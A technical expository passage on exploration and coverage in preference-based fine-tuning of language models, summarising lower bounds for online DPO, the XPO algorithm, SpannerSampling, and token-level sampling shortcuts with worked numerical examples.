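On-policy sampling improves coverage only after the base policy has produced something informative, which can take extremely long. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for online DPO, which in each round draws two responses from the current policy, has them compared, and refits. They use the KL-regularised objective with penalty weight $1/\eta$. For any $\eta$ above about 11.5, some problem with only two responses has the following property: with constant probability, every policy from the first $\frac12e^{\eta/8}$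 rounds has a regularised loss of at least $1/8$. That is about 260 rounds for $\eta=50$ and about 134,000 for $\eta=100$.

Suppose the rare response has reward 1 and the common one has reward 0, and the reference policy gives the rare response with probability $1/C$, where $C=e^{\eta/8}$. Always giving the rare response incurs a penalty of $\frac1\eta\log C=1/8$, so its regularised value is $7/8$, while the reference policy's value is only $1/C$. In $C/2$ rounds the learner draws at most $C$ responses, and with a probability of about 30% or more, none of them is the rare one. In that case every comparison is between the common response and itself, so the learner gains no information and the DPO objective is the same for every policy. The learner has no reason to leave the reference policy and keeps a loss of more than 0.6. The two-instance argument still holds here despite the interaction,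 because the learner may ask about any response it draws but never draws the rare one.

This failure comes from how online DPO samples responses. Xie and colleagues propose a modified algorithm, XPO, which compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy has already produced. In the two-response problem, that probability must shift to the rare response, so the learner soon samples it. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO learns efficiently even when the reference policy covers good responses poorly. In a preliminary language-model experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data.

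Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of labels from the number of responses the learner has to generate. For linear rewards with $d$ features, XPO needs a number of labels of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no coverage coefficient. The cost moves to computation. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm that obtains responses by sampling needs at least order

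$$\min\big(C,\ e^{\eta R}\big)$$

draws, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the regularised optimum and $R$ is the largest reward. As shown earlier, that coefficient never exceeds $e^{\eta R}$, so the bound is simply $C$. It holds even if the learner may draw from any policy in its class. In the two-response problem such a learner could draw from a policy that favours the rare response and find it at once, so the general bound must rely on harder problems.

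These two results set a minimum number of draws from a model, not of human labels, although Kim and colleagues read them as a minimum number of samples for every learner, online or offline. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good response on each draw, a learner needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, but it does not need three million human judgements. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses many draws from the base model to narrow the search and asks for rewards on only a few of them. It needs a number of labels polynomial in $d$, $\eta$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and a number of draws polynomial in $C$ and the number of labels.

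Changing the training objective alone is provably not enough. No algorithm that explores only with policies from its own class and outputs one of them can be efficient in both labels and computation, even if its computation can grow polynomially with $C$. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by drawing extra samples when it generates responses and selecting among them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *The Coverage Principle* that the probability a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses determines whether later training can succeed. The same holds for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best.

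A developer doesn't need to draw a rare response from the base model if a person, a different model or a search procedure can supply it. Suppose the base model gives the response once in 1,000,000 draws, and its reward is 0.5 above or below that of the usual answer. About 100 direct comparisons are then enough to determine which is better with an error of less than 1%. The response's probability under the base model doesn't affect this number, because the developer includes the response in every comparison. In the two-instance argument, $D$ no longer contains the factor $1/C$.

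Kim and colleagues use this kind of access in a two-round version of their algorithm. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to make every feature difference easy to estimate. The algorithm then needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, with no coverage constant. A developer can prepare the fixed half before training starts, so a well-designed offline dataset can replace much of the exploration. However, choosing the fixed set requires searching over all possible responses to each prompt, which is impossible for long texts without a shortcut.

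The learner must also choose which responses to write. Suppose $K$ unseen responses have unrelated rewards, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, and the learner can query the exact reward of any $m$ of them. If each response is equally likely to be the good one, the learner finds it with probability at most $(m+1)/K$. For at least one choice of the good response, the learner's expected loss is therefore at least $1-(m+1)/K$, which is about 0.99 for a million responses and 10,000 queries. Features that link the responses reduce this search, because the reward of one response then gives information about others.

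Foster and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses the fact that text is generated one token at a time. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50% given the tokens before it, has a probability of about 1 in 1,000,000, but a learner that can restart generation from any prefix needs only a few attempts to produce each next token. If they also assume that the optimal regularised value is linear in known features, they can replace the coverage coefficient of the whole response with that of single tokens, which is 2 in this example. The learner must be able to tell from the features whether a prefix is promising. If only a complete and correct response earns a reward and nothing marks the prefixes that lead to it, sampling single tokens does not help the learner find the right sequence.
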